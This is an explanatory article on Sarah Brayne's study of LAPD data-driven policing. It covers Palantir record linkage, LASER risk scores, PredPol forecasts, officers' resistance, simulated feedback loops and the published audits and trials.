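# Sarah Brayne's "Predict and Surveil": Data, Discretion and Policing in Los Angeles

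## The book, its thesis and how Brayne studied the police

*Predict and Surveil: Data, Discretion, and the Future of Policing* (Oxford University Press, 2020) is a book by the sociologist Sarah Brayne about how the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) uses large databases and crime-prediction software. Brayne followed the department's work from 2013 to 2018. The LAPD is the third-largest local police force in the United States and among the most advanced in its use of data. "Discretion" in the subtitle means the freedom to decide how to act where the rules leave a choice, such as whom to stop, which street to drive down, and what to write on a card afterwards. Brayne argues that people in and around the department still exercise this discretion, but in places where outsiders are less likely to see it. Supporters of data-driven policing often hope that software will replace it with something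 more objective.

Brayne earned a degree in sociology at the University of British Columbia and a doctorate at Princeton, then held a postdoctoral post at Microsoft Research. She was an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin when the book appeared and is now an associate professor at Stanford, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile *Sarah Brayne*. She told David Eil in Probable Cause Vision's podcast *Bonus Episode 7* (2021) that she went to graduate school to study mass incarceration, found that many people were already doing so, and turned to policing because people encounter the police before they go to prison. Her earlier research used survey data to study "system avoidance", her term for the tendency of people who have had contact with the criminal justice system to stay away from hospitals, banks, schools and formal jobs, all of which keep records.

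Brayne reported the first half of her Los Angeles fieldwork in *Big Data Surveillance* (2017), an article in the *American Sociological Review*. The book covers about twice as much time. Chapter 1 is an introduction, and chapter 2 covers the history of police data. Chapter 3 is about dragnet surveillance, the collection of data on everyone rather than only on suspects, much of it through a platform from the company Palantir. Chapter 4 is about directed surveillance, in which police use scores and forecasts to focus on particular people and places. Chapter 5 describes how officers resist being tracked themselves. The last three chapters cover inequality, the law and proposals for change.

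### The thesis

Brayne's central claim is that big data could reduce inequality and discrimination, but "as currently used it increases inequality while appearing to be objective". The legal scholar Stephen Galoob quotes this passage from the book's opening pages in *Nightmarish Implements* (2021). The claim rests on a second one, that data are "fundamentally social". People decide what data to collect, on whom and for what purpose, she told Alex Reshanov for *How Bias Sneaks into Big-Data Policing* (2020), and they do so inside organisations that already have priorities, preferences and constraints. A record of a street stop, for example, exists because an officer chose to make the stop and write it down. Someone else chose to load that record into a searchable system, and another person chose how much weight it should carry in the score that a patrol officer reads at the start of a shift.

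In her 2017 article, Brayne defines big data as a data environment that is vast, fast, disparate (drawn from many separate institutions) and digital. She asks which institutions the data came from and how they came to be in one place, whereas standard definitions list properties of the data, such as their variety.

*Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2021), a companion paper, states the point about discretion most sharply. It compares Brayne's police fieldwork with Angèle Christin's in a midsized criminal court. In both places, people justified algorithms as more objective and efficient than human judgment. Brayne and Christin conclude that the algorithms instead moved discretion to less visible, and so less accountable, parts of both organisations.

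Brayne takes seriously the hopeful part of her thesis, that data could improve policing. People rely on stereotypes most when they must decide quickly and know little, so an officer with fuller and more accurate information might rely on them less. Digital systems also leave records that outsiders could use to audit the police. But Brayne told Probable Cause Vision that she did not see officers rely less on stereotypes in practice.

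The article also describes three ways data could deepen inequality. First, police watch people already under suspicion more closely, based on a score that one captain described as "just math". Second, surveillance reaches more people, and it expands faster in poor and minority neighbourhoods because police gather most of their data there. Third, people who fear leaving a trace may avoid clinics, schools or banks that they need. Brayne saw the first two at work in Los Angeles, at least in outline. She extrapolates the third from her earlier survey research, which measured avoidance among people with criminal justice contact in general and did not examine the LAPD's software.

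### How the LAPD came to rely on data

Police were using data to predict crime long before computers. In the early twentieth century, American reformers tried to free police departments from corrupt politicians and make policing more scientific. Their best-known tool was the pin map, on which pushpins marked past crimes so that officers could look for patterns. In a *Book Review* (2020) for the London School of Economics, Sam di Bella notes Brayne's emphasis on a side effect of reform. Once departments were free of politicians' direct control, they could also decide for themselves which technologies to adopt and how.

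Police patrol in the 1970s still meant mostly driving around at random, responding quickly to emergency calls and investigating crimes afterwards. Research suggested that none of this did much to reduce crime, and departments began to concentrate officers on "hot spots". In 1994 the New York police set up CompStat, a management system that links crime figures to enforcement figures and uses regular briefings to press local commanders for results. It reached Los Angeles in 2002. William Bratton, a former New York police commissioner who became chief of the LAPD, began working with federal agencies in 2008 to find out whether police could forecast crime. The forecasting program PredPol grew out of his collaboration with academics at the University of California, Los Angeles.

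Meanwhile the federal government was making the LAPD keep better data on its own officers. Investigations of the department in the 1990s had followed the police beating of Rodney King, a Black motorist, and the Rampart scandal, in which more than 25 members of an anti-gang unit were investigated or charged and over 100 criminal cases collapsed. From 2001 to 2009 the department operated under a consent decree, a settlement with the Department of Justice that was binding as a court order. The decree's requirements included a new computer system, TEAMS II, to identify officers who posed a risk. Brayne argues that the decree's influence spread well beyond personnel management and got the whole department used to sharing information and basing decisions on numbers. Some of the methods the LAPD later used to monitor the public therefore began as oversight of its officers.

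Many officials blamed the attacks of 11 September 2001 on a failure to share intelligence. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 then committed more than $17 billion to state and local governments for law enforcement. Federal funds also supported 78 "fusion centers", offices where local, state and federal agencies share information. Southern California's center, the Joint Regional Intelligence Center, started using Palantir in 2009, and the LAPD followed in 2011.

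Under court orders to shrink its overcrowded prisons, California passed AB 109, a law that moved the supervision of released prisoners whose offences were non-violent, non-serious and non-sexual from the state to county probation officers and local police. Los Angeles County received about 500 additional people a month as a result. Local agencies wanted a quick way to sort them by risk, which meant joining up records that different agencies held separately.

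### Efficiency or legitimacy

Sociologists have two broad explanations for why an organisation buys tools like these. The technical explanation is that managers adopt big data because it helps them predict better and do more with scarce staff, and AB 109 fits it well. The institutional explanation is that managers adopt big data because people expect a modern organisation to have it, so using data brings legitimacy whether or not anyone has shown that it works.

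Much of what Brayne saw points to the second. At surveillance industry conferences, she expected police to describe their needs and ask vendors for help, but more often the vendors demonstrated a product in another setting, usually a military one, and asked the police whether they would like something similar. One captain told her he felt pressure to adopt forecasting because he did not want to be the last to sign on. She told Reshanov that when she began the fieldwork, departments usually chose a new platform with "zero evidence of its efficacy". Di Bella highlights her observation that precincts would find new tools to spend leftover grant money on.

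Efficiency may still have been a motive. Five hundred extra people a month is a substantial workload, and the captains who adopted forecasting first did so largely voluntarily, before there were many others to imitate. The two explanations may apply to different captains at different dates.

### Getting in

Police are known for being closed to researchers, and Brayne had no prior connection to the LAPD. She approached senior officers first because she reasoned that, in an organisation run by chain of command, their permission would carry down the ranks, whereas a friendly patrol officer could not get her the next interview. She got one meeting with a captain and ended it by asking whether anyone could take her on a ride-along, a shift in a patrol car that she describes as a seven- or eight-hour interview. At the end of the ride she asked for another captain's email address. Researchers call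 this method of finding each contact through the previous one snowball sampling. She told Probable Cause Vision that her first six weeks consisted largely of rejections, ignored emails and loitering around division offices. Later, officers began to invite her to meetings and phone her after a shift, and one offered her a helicopter ride.

Officers most feared a journalist who would learn a little and write a hostile story. Brayne told them that she was a student and that nothing she wrote would appear for years. According to a programme note for another podcast interview, in the directory fyyd, her gender and her status as a potential "pencil geek" also affected how they responded to her.

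Brayne found civilian staff often more candid and more critical than sworn officers. If she asked someone in the fugitive warrants unit how to do something on a particular platform, she might be told that the answer was "law enforcement sensitive". A civilian in information technology would answer the same question by telling her which dataset he would query. Civilians have not been through the police academy and, as di Bella points out, do not belong to the officers' union. Their openness helped the study but probably skews it a little, because the fullest technical descriptions are likely to come from people who run the systems and do not make arrests. The more guarded units remain harder to study.

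She also checked her facts with the police as she went, asking whether she had described a tool correctly or what an acronym stood for. They generally accepted her descriptions but disagreed with her about what the facts meant. When she told one captain that the police could now monitor people who had never had any contact with them, he said this was wrong. She raised the example of license plate readers, cameras that record every passing car. He called them an exception, while she thought they showed where police surveillance was heading.

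### The design

For the article, Brayne interviewed and observed 75 people over two and a half years, and she returned to 31 of them one to five more times to follow how tools and information spread through the department. These figures cover only the article, not the whole book. Her subjects worked in patrol, investigation and crime analysis, and in specialised divisions from Robbery-Homicide to Air Support. She shadowed analysts while they answered detectives' requests. Outside the LAPD, she interviewed people at the county sheriff's department, the fusion center, federal agencies in Washington, and Palantir and PredPol, and she read police and military training manuals. In *Predict and surveil*, a review of the book in a public administration journal, Zanti (2023) adds that Brayne also spent time with officers off duty. Brayne used this range of sources to compare what vendors and manuals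 promise with what officers do on a shift and how they explain it.

Brayne made clever use of the LAPD's uneven adoption of new tools. The department has 21 geographic areas, and in the early years each captain had a good deal of freedom over whether to use the tools. One division in the San Fernando Valley began using PredPol in 2012, and nine more had joined it by March 2015. Brayne could therefore visit divisions before and after they adopted forecasting, and ask people in the same jobs how their work had changed. This gave better evidence of change than a single visit to a department that already used the software. It still falls well short of an experiment, because keen captains chose to go first and may have run their divisions differently anyway.

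### What one department can show

This kind of study lets Brayne report what an officer does with a forecast on a quiet night, what a captain believes the forecast is for, and how one recorded stop helps bring about the next. Interviews alone would probably have missed some of this. On her first ride-along, she watched a sergeant type his location into a laptop by hand, asked why the car did not report it automatically, and learned that the officers' union had kept the trackers switched off. That exchange led to a chapter on officers' resistance.

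A sample of 75 people, reached by referral, in a department of nearly 13,000 employees cannot establish how common a practice is, and what one detective says may not be true of the others. Brayne also did not design the fieldwork to measure crime. Christopher Slobogin notes in his review for the online law journal Jotwell that she saw cases in which technology was "plainly useful", but she calls measuring efficacy "complicated", and di Bella complains that she avoids the question. Her observations stop at arrest, so they cannot show what happens to the data in court.

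It is harder to judge how far the findings apply to other cities. Brayne chose the LAPD because it was ahead of other departments, and she thought its practices might forecast theirs. A smaller force with no past consent decree, no fusion center nearby and no vendors competing for its business could buy the same software and use it quite differently, or hardly at all.

The same limits apply to the main thesis. In 2017 Brayne wrote that the effect of big data surveillance on inequality "remains an open empirical question" and that the new practices "may be implicated" in reproducing it. In the book, three years later, she uses the unqualified verb "increases". More fieldwork could make her more confident about how the process works. But to show that the tools increased inequality in Los Angeles, researchers would have to compare stops and arrests across neighbourhoods and racial groups before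 and after each division adopted them, and separate the software's effect from that of other changes the captains made.

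## What Brayne saw: mass data collection and officers' resistance

In her 2017 article, Brayne describes five ways police surveillance changed as the LAPD adopted big data. She ranks them by how far each departed from older practice.

| Older practice | Practice with big data | Degree of change |
|---|---|---|
| Officers judge from experience how risky a person is | Officers also have a numerical risk score | Small |
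| Police use data to respond to past crimes and explain them | Police also use data to forecast crimes | Small |
| Officers search a database when they have a question | Software also notifies officers when new data match a standing request | Moderate |
| Databases cover people whom the police have stopped, arrested or charged | Databases also cover people who have had no contact with the police | Large |
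| Each institution keeps its records in its own system | One platform joins the records, including some from outside criminal justice | Large |

The ranking is Brayne's judgment, based on interviews and observation. She puts risk scores and crime forecasts, the tools most people associate with predictive policing, at the bottom because she sees them as old police habits in numerical form. She thinks police practice changed more when officers could look up people they had no reason to suspect. She also sees the five shifts as moving the LAPD from traditional policing, which responds to crimes, towards intelligence work, which gathers information beforehand and looks for patterns in it. Court decisions that made it easier to stop people had started that move before big data arrived.

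### How Palantir joins records

Palantir began in 2004 with some early funding from the CIA's venture capital firm and first designed its software for national defence. Before the LAPD bought the platform, officers looked up criminal records, license plates and traffic citations in separate systems. Palantir's software searches them together. It treats each person, car, address, phone number and document as an object, and users "tag" objects by labelling them and linking them to one another. An officer who starts with a warrant can follow the links to a person, that person's car, the places where cameras photographed the car, and the emergency calls from a given address. The software can show the results on a map, a timeline or a diagram of connections.

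More than 1,300 people in the region had trained on Palantir by the time of Brayne's article. One captain told her that he found an icon for another database whenever he opened the login screen. A recent addition was a list of foreclosed properties, which the police could now map against crime. Using foreclosure lists for policing is an example of "function creep", in which data collected for one purpose are later used for another. Brayne also found police using data from repossession and debt collection agencies, social media, electronic road tolls and utility bills. Her interviewees were working on adding camera feeds from hospitals and universities, addresses from contact lens rebates, and customers' phone numbers from pizza chains. Some found it simpler to buy private data than to collect their own, because private collection faces fewer legal limits.

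Schneier on Security's *Palantir's Surveillance Service for Law Enforcement* (2019) offers some independent support for this picture. It summarises a Palantir user manual for police that the news site Motherboard obtained. According to the manual, an officer with only a name can find someone's email address, phone numbers, past and present addresses and bank accounts. If the name is linked to a license plate, the officer can also see where the car has been. The manual is good evidence of what the software can do if a department supplies the data, but weaker evidence of how officers use it.

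The LAPD's data systems were very messy in practice. Di Bella quotes the book's description of a patchwork of older systems, many of which could not exchange data. Karolina La Fors, a researcher at the University of Twente who also reviewed the book, notes Brayne's observation that some officers did not know which data they were searching. When a series of robberies crossed into Santa Monica, a neighbouring city with its own police, the LAPD had to telephone for the information. Brayne told David Eil on his podcast, Probable Causation, that the extent of the surveillance would shock her one day, and the next day she would find that nobody had yet linked some basic records.

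### Alerts, plate readers and the secondary network

To set an alert, an officer draws a boundary on a map, or names a person, car or address, and chooses what kind of event matters, such as a new warrant. When a matching record arrives, the software sends a message to the officer's phone. An ordinary search shows only what is in the database at that moment. Before these alerts, the police knew where someone was in real time only if an officer was following that person, came across them or received a tip.

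Alerts can help officers plan. An interviewee at the regional intelligence center described drawing a boundary around a house before a search, so he would be alerted to a gun registered next door or a warrant for assault down the street. Alerts can also connect crimes that different divisions are investigating. One captain gave the example of robberies at medical marijuana clinics. A detective could request alerts for anything that combined marijuana, robbery and a six-foot Black man, and then get on with other work. "I like throwing the net out there," the captain told Brayne. The software finds the matches, but the detective chooses to include race and height, and so decides which men it brings to police attention.

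License plate readers gather data on an even larger scale. Police mount these cameras on patrol cars and at intersections. For every passing car, the reader takes one photograph of the plate and another of the whole vehicle, and records the time, date and location. Police can compare the plates with a list of stolen cars, or search for every car that passed a certain place. Brayne found that they most often store the readings for possible use in later investigations. Over time, the readings can show someone's routine. One analyst saw that a person of interest often parked near the same intersection at night and concluded that he probably lived or hid nearby.

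License plate readings helped solve a series of copper wire thefts. Police knew where and roughly when three of the thefts took place. They drew a circle around each place in Palantir, set the time limits and searched for any plate that had appeared in all three circles. The search led them to the car involved. Each condition was based on a known theft, and few cars would meet all three by chance. A delivery van on a regular route might, though, and a plate doesn't show who was driving.

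License plate readers record everyone who drives past, but police put them mainly in higher-crime areas, so people who drive there are much more likely to have their movements recorded. Other people enter police data because of someone they know, and Brayne calls them the "secondary surveillance network". This often starts when an officer stops someone and fills in a field interview card, which has space on the back for the names of companions. Once a clerk or officer has entered the card, Palantir can show the stopped person at the centre of a web, with lines to siblings, lovers, housemates, co-workers, cars and phone numbers. Officers can extend the web to friends of friends for as far as they have data. They can also "autotrack" people in the web to receive an alert if one of them later comes into contact with the police or another government agency.

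The Intercept's *How the LAPD and Palantir Use Data to Justify Racist Policing* (2021) recounts a case from the book in which police mounted a plate reader outside a hospital emergency room. A sergeant explained that friends or relatives often dropped off an injured person and drove away, and the plates helped police work out who knew the victim. Someone could therefore enter a police network by driving a wounded friend to hospital. Such connections sometimes helped investigators with serious crimes. Slobogin's review in Jotwell describes analysts looking for a trafficking suspect through his siblings' addresses and finding reports of strange events at one of them.

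### Searches as a sign of suspicion

The software also records police searches, and officers treat those records as evidence. If analysts in Los Angeles and San Francisco run similar searches, the system can alert them that they may be looking for the same person. Brayne found another use more troubling. A detective looking up a juvenile in a national database showed her that he could see how many times other users had searched for the same name. "Just because you haven't been arrested doesn't mean you haven't been caught," he said. He reasoned that people who do nothing wrong are not searched for many times over their lives.

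A count of searches measures how interested the police have been in someone. Ten officers may have searched for a name because each had a separate reason, or because one had a weak reason and nine others noticed the growing count. Witnesses and victims also give police reasons to look up a name. The detective could not distinguish these cases from the number alone. Brayne does not report how many of his colleagues reasoned as he did, although di Bella describes this reasoning as something she noticed among officers more generally.

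### From 140 million records to 13 people

The book's most detailed example of a Palantir search is a demonstration. The Intercept describes how Brayne watched one of the company's engineers search for a hypothetical man of average build in a black four-door sedan. The engineer narrowed 140 million records to 2 million, then to 160,000, and finally to 13 people, and checked which of them had been arrested before.

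To reach a short list, the engineer had to guess that the car dated from between 2002 and 2005 and that the man was heavy-set, although the second guess did not fit the description he began with. If the car had been a 2006 model, the search would have removed the culprit and still produced a short list, and a detective could not have told from the list that he was missing. Most of the narrowing came at the end, where the engineer discarded more than 12,000 records for each one he kept. The final check made matters worse, because a previous arrest is weak evidence that someone drove this particular car, and checking for one mostly favours suspects the police already know.

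Brayne asked what would happen if the system produced a false positive, meaning an innocent person who matched the search. "I don't know," the engineer replied. The example shows how easily a user can add assumptions to a search and get a result that looks precise, but because the suspect was imaginary, it cannot show how often real searches go wrong.

Police made a similar guess in a real murder investigation. A sergeant told Brayne about a body left in a remote spot near a tourist attraction. A plate reader there had recorded three cars in the relevant period, from Utah, New Mexico and Compton, a city just south of Los Angeles. The police assumed that the Compton car was the most likely to be involved. Its registered owner was listed in a gang database as a member of a gang at war with the victim's. They used this to get a search warrant, searched the car for trace evidence and arrested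 the owner. Unlike the engineer, they could test their guess against physical evidence. But they had no comparable reason to look into the two out-of-state drivers, and the story comes from a sergeant describing a success.

### How officers resisted

Officers could track other people's cars but resisted being tracked themselves. Their patrol cars had locators that could report their position every five seconds, but the union had kept them turned off. Di Bella suggests that officers understood function creep better than most people and could not be sure what else the department would do with the location data. But in March 2015, after long negotiations, the LAPD turned the locators on in Central Bureau, one of its four geographic bureaus.

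Officers also resisted in less formal ways. Some tore off the antennae their cars needed for voice recording, which led to what the book calls a "rash of antennae malfunction". Some entered false information into their cars' systems. One group bought their captain a Ouija board, a game for contacting spirits, to mock his faith in algorithms. When Brayne asked about crime forecasts, most patrol officers gave some version of "I already know where the crime's at".

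According to Brayne, officers resisted because they feared that managers would use the new data to watch them and that the knowledge they had built up over years on the street would lose its value ("deskilling"). Managers, who had less to fear from either, resisted less. Brayne and Christin found the same two fears among legal professionals in the criminal court that Christin studied. Police and legal professionals both resisted by dragging their feet and obscuring the data. These similarities make it less likely that the officers' resistance came only from police culture or from one strong union.

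The fear of being watched explains officers' resistance to the locators and antennae very well, but the evidence for deskilling is thinner. An officer who says he already knows where crime happens may be defending his status, or he may be right that the forecast adds nothing. One sergeant described the department's data analysis centre as "worthless", and an officer on Brayne's first ride-along carried a paper printout of the forecast because the car's laptop could barely load a web browser. La Fors accepts that the book's evidence points to some deskilling as a by-product of the algorithms, but thinks more research is needed to show how far the algorithms changed the balance of power among police staff. In her own article, Brayne offers deskilling only as part of the reason officers "may" object.

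When officers told one captain that they had worked an area for ten years and knew where its crime was, his reply was "why is there still crime there if you're so knowledgeable?" The exchange helps explain why officers felt threatened, since their commander was using the software to question the value of their experience. His argument was weak, because an officer can know exactly where cars are stolen and still be unable to stop the thefts. The captain's question would apply equally to the software if crime continued after ten years of forecasts.

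Resistance also affects the data. Officers entered their own figures for how many minutes they spent in each forecast area. If some exaggerated, any later evaluation of the forecasts that used those figures would include patrol time that never happened.

Di Bella notes that officers' dislike of surveillance did not lead them to sympathise with the people they monitored.

### Did discretion move?

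Brayne's larger claim is that discretion moved to less visible places. To establish this, she needs to show that the people who used to make a decision now have less say in it and that others have more. Evidence that officers still use their judgment after the software arrives shows only that the software did not replace it. The book and article contain both kinds of evidence, and it helps to follow a decision from the vendor to the street.

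Palantir's staff probably gained some power. According to Slobogin, the LAPD did not fully control which information the platform used or how it was combined, and trade secrecy hid the details even from the department. He concludes that the company's employees were making decisions that police used to make. Yet officers praised Palantir for accommodating what they wanted, and the captain who admired the foreclosure data described the police and the company developing it together. Palantir and police managers seem to have shared these decisions, though it is unclear from Brayne's interviews how much each decided.

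The case for a transfer of discretion is clearer with crime forecasts. A supervisor told Brayne that crime had fallen so low that people now reacted to three or four offences, where a cluster had once meant ten or twelve. He preferred the software because people could not "sort out what's noise". Analysts and supervisors used to decide what counted as a pattern, but in his division some of that work passed to the designers of PredPol.

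Brayne's best evidence is on alerts. Dispatch centers used to broadcast news of urgent incidents and suspects. Brayne compared divisions that adopted the tools at different times and found that data now passed through fewer people before reaching an officer as an alert. Whoever sets the terms for the alerts now decides what deserves attention. In one pilot project that matched similar cases across the country, an FBI unit set the terms, far from the detectives who would receive the results.

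Managers mostly kept the discretion they already had. One captain called person-based prediction "a civil liberties nightmare" and said he would never adopt it, but his division adopted it after he left. In another division, police calculated that they needed 51 helicopter flights a week to reduce crime. This gave commanders a reason to fly but did not limit them, and police often flew 80 or 90 times a week.

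Patrol officers also kept most of their discretion. They still decided whom to stop, what to write on the card, and what to do in a forecast area and for how long. The forecast did influence where some of them drove. A sergeant with Brayne once went to a forecast area out of curiosity, without being ordered to, because he did not know the area for crime and the location seemed odd to him. *Algorithmic crime prevention. From abstract police to precision policing*, a separate study of predictive policing, also supports the view that officers' discretion still matters in daily use. It cites Sandhu and Fussey (2020), in *The ‘uberization of policing’*, for the same conclusion. These findings support the view that officers kept discretion, but they do not establish whether some of it moved elsewhere.

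Brayne also claims that big data shifted decisions about admissible evidence from judges to police. Her fieldwork ended at arrest, so this claim rests on her reading of the law.

Brayne's claim about visibility depends on who is looking. People know when an officer stops them in the street, but they don't learn that a detective has set an alert for them, and defence lawyers told Brayne they had no idea how their clients first came under suspicion. However, a search leaves a record, while a detective's private hunch does not. Palantir told Brayne that its software restricts access and keeps logs that users cannot alter. An auditor with those logs could see more of a detective's reasoning than a supervisor could have seen in 1990. But nobody Brayne spoke to could name an audit of how the LAPD used Palantir. Some audits may have taken place without her interviewees' knowledge, but if so, people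 who used the system every day had no reason to expect that anyone would check their searches.

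## Risk scores, crime forecasts and feedback loops

The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General eventually audited the LAPD's risk scores and crime forecasts in its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). The review covers the two programmes at the centre of Brayne's account of directed surveillance. Operation LASER ranked people and marked out places for extra patrol, while PredPol forecast where property crime was likely.

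### Points and bulletins

The LAPD designed LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration) with a research company, Justice & Security Strategies, and launched it in the Newton Division in 2011. Uchida, Swatt and colleagues, in *Los Angeles, California Smart Policing Initiative*, say its purpose was to reduce gun violence in particular neighbourhoods. Its designers compared it to laser surgery because police were meant to remove violent repeat offenders and leave the people around them largely undisturbed.

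Before the rules changed in 2017, analysts in each division read arrest reports, crime reports and field interview cards, looking for violence or guns. They gave points to the people they picked out, and the 12 with the most points became the division's "chronic offenders".

| Criterion | Points from 2011 | Points from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 5 for any on the person's record | 5 for each arrest in the past two years |
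| Guns | 5 for any prior arrest with a handgun | 5 for each incident in the past two years |
| Gang membership | 5 | 5 |
| Parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Police contact | 1 for each | 1 for each |

Under the first set of rules, the four large criteria could produce only five totals, from 0 to 20, so many people would tie. An officer told Brayne that filling in cards every day mattered because the police needed "something to pull them apart". Someone's place in the top 12 could therefore depend on how often the police had stopped him.

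The points also had a legal appeal, because the formula gave officers in the same division a reason for each name. The officers knew that federal rules barred them from targeting people by race, and they did not want to seem to be compiling a list of gang members.

Analysts then used Palantir to produce a bulletin on each chronic offender, with a photograph, address, vehicles, criminal history and recent police contacts. The people on these bulletins were not necessarily wanted for anything, and the bulletins included an approved warning that they did not by themselves justify a stop or an arrest. Captains could assign officers to send the person a letter, knock on his door or check that he was following his parole conditions. Some officers also described sending undercover units to watch the highest scorers. Brayne calls this "stratified surveillance", meaning that the police watch people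 more or less closely according to their scores.

### How a stop raises the score behind it

Police need a legal reason to detain someone, but there are many in traffic and pedestrian rules. One officer described stopping someone with a high score for jaywalking one day and for failing to signal the next. "So that's two points," he told Brayne. Officers could also talk to someone who was free to leave and fill in a card during the conversation. Each card raised the person's score, which gave the next officer more reason to take an interest in them.

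In an invented example of this feedback, a man starts with 10 points because he is on parole and police list him as a gang member. He behaves the same way for 26 weeks. Each stop adds one point, and his expected number of stops each week is 0.2 + 0.02 × his score. He can expect 0.4 stops in the first week, which raises his expected score to 10.4 and his expected stops in the second week to 0.408. After 26 weeks, his expected score is about 23.5. It would be 15.2 if officers ignored his score and stopped him at the basic rate of 0.2 a week.

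The gap of 8.3 points comes from police attention, since his conduct is the same in both cases. About 5.2 points come from the extra stops that his first 10 points lead to. The other 3.1 come from stops that earlier stops made more likely, and only these strictly result from a feedback loop. These points compound, and after a year he would have about 46 points, compared with 20.4 if officers ignored the score.

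The strength of the feedback loop in Los Angeles depends partly on which stops counted. The officer in Brayne's account said every police contact earned a point. LAPD staff told the Inspector General that only "quality" contacts did, meaning those whose cards mentioned a gun, although no written rule defined the term. Under that definition, the jaywalking stop would have added no points. But the database credited several people with between 20 and 45 quality contacts, and probably not all of those involved guns. Divisions may have counted contacts differently.

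The Inspector General's staff visited eight divisions and found that two did not use the points. Five took names from officers' informal referrals, and three divisions reported calculating the points afterwards so that they could enter those people in the database. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had a score of zero. Scoring people afterwards is some of the best evidence for Brayne's thesis about discretion, because it presented officers' opinions as numbers.

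The audit gives less support to the idea that people in the database were stopped constantly. Nearly half of them had at most one update to their entry, and officers who went looking for someone usually failed to find him. For the 14 people with the most updates, the auditors could attribute only 12 face-to-face contacts to LASER. But they could not tell whether about half of all the recorded activity was related to the programme, and an officer who stopped someone for jaywalking after recognising him from a bulletin might never have recorded the connection. One division's bulletins advised officers to stop the person, or in later versions to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so". At least one division therefore encouraged the feedback loop in writing, but nobody has measured how strong the loop was on average.

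### Forecasting places

PredPol used three facts about each past crime: its type, place and time. It relied on the "near-repeat" idea that after one crime, the risk of another nearby goes up for a while. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, published the algorithm, which they adapted from models of earthquake aftershocks. They divided the map into boxes 150 metres across and estimated a crime rate for each box:

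rate in box n at time t = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μₙ, is the box's long-term background rate. The sum adds a temporary increase for each past crime in the box, where tᵢ is when that crime happened. On average, each crime sets off θ further crimes, and ω controls how quickly the extra risk fades. The software ranked the boxes, and officers received a map of the top 20 for their shift. By 2019 the LAPD was using PredPol only for vehicle theft and for burglary and theft from vehicles.

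The Markup (2021) reports that the company argued that leaving race out of the data "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations". That claim is too strong because, in a segregated city, the place of a crime reveals a good deal about the race of the people who live there, and police records are an uneven sample of crime. Brayne writes that the records are uneven because police see more of what happens in public, people who distrust the police report less to them, and officers concentrate on Black neighbourhoods more than rates of drug use and crime would warrant. The share of crimes that victims do not report ranges from under 17 per cent to over 68 per cent, depending on the offence.

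But victims report most car thefts, and Brayne says in a note that place-based forecasts are least biased for such crimes. Her general objection to police data is therefore weaker against the forecasts the LAPD used than it would be against forecasts of drug crime.

### Simulated loops

The best-known simulation concerned drug crime. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records from Oakland, California. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than other areas. The algorithm would have sent police to Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents.

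Lum and Isaac then assumed that extra patrols would discover 20 per cent more crime wherever they went, and added those crimes to the algorithm's data. The algorithm calculated a steadily higher probability that crime was concentrated in the places it had already picked.

Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime, and that people do not always take drugs at home. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, that she and Isaac had chosen drugs because a health survey offered a measure of drug use that did not come from the police. She also said, correctly, that the feedback result would hold even if their map of drug users were wrong. But the result does depend on the 20 per cent figure, which they assumed rather than observed.

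In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) worked out mathematically when such a loop grows out of control. They modelled two neighbourhoods as an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each neighbourhood. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the only officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes in, which makes the neighbourhood more likely to be drawn again.

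If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the urn's final mix depends on luck and on the balls it started with, which stand for past records, so it is not reliably half and half. If an officer finds crime on 10 per cent of visits to one neighbourhood and 11 per cent of visits to the other, the second eventually gets all the patrols, although its correct share would be 52.4 per cent.

This extreme result occurs only if every record comes from police patrols. Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby, and Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the loop without removing it. By their formula, if reports and police discoveries have equal weight in the same example, the busier neighbourhood ends up with about 53.6 per cent of patrols, close to the correct share. This assumes that reported crime rates in both neighbourhoods match the true rates. When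 Ensign and colleagues ran PredPol's own algorithm on the Oakland data, it seemed prone to the loop even with many reported crimes included.

They also proposed a fix. If police go to a neighbourhood 90 per cent of the time, the department should discard 90 per cent of the crimes officers discover there before updating the forecast, but keep the crimes that residents report. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the correct shares.

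Judging by the model, LASER seems to have had a more serious feedback problem than PredPol. Only police can create a police contact, so that part of LASER's score resembles the urn with no reports from residents. PredPol's data on car thefts came largely from victims' reports. Unequal reporting could still distort the forecasts, but sending patrols to an area does not itself produce car thefts.

### The trials and the crime figures

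Mohler and colleagues tested PredPol in three LAPD divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, an analyst and the algorithm separately marked 20 boxes on a map for each shift, and a random draw decided which map officers received. The officers did not know there were two kinds of map. This allowed a fair comparison, over 510 days, between the algorithm and the department's existing practice. In tests of accuracy in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, the algorithm predicted between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts.

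The evidence on crime prevention is weaker. At average levels of patrol, crime fell by 7.4 per cent with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5 per cent with the analysts', and only the first figure was statistically significant. But two of the trial's own researchers concede in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) that the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm prevented more crime than the analysts did. The trial also randomised which maps officers received, not how long they patrolled. Officers visited the boxes when they had time, and they may have had less time on busy days with more crime. Ratcliffe (2020) reports similar difficulties in estimating and preventing crime in such small areas in a randomised trial in Philadelphia.

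Later use of PredPol in Los Angeles was often very light. In January 2019, police cars made 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes, and about 74 per cent lasted less than a minute. The most visited box contained an LAPD building. The department's two systems for counting patrol time also gave very different totals. For one division, Palantir recorded 3,877 hours in a year, while PredPol's own system recorded 901. Visits this short were unlikely to prevent much crime, and most of them probably did little harm.

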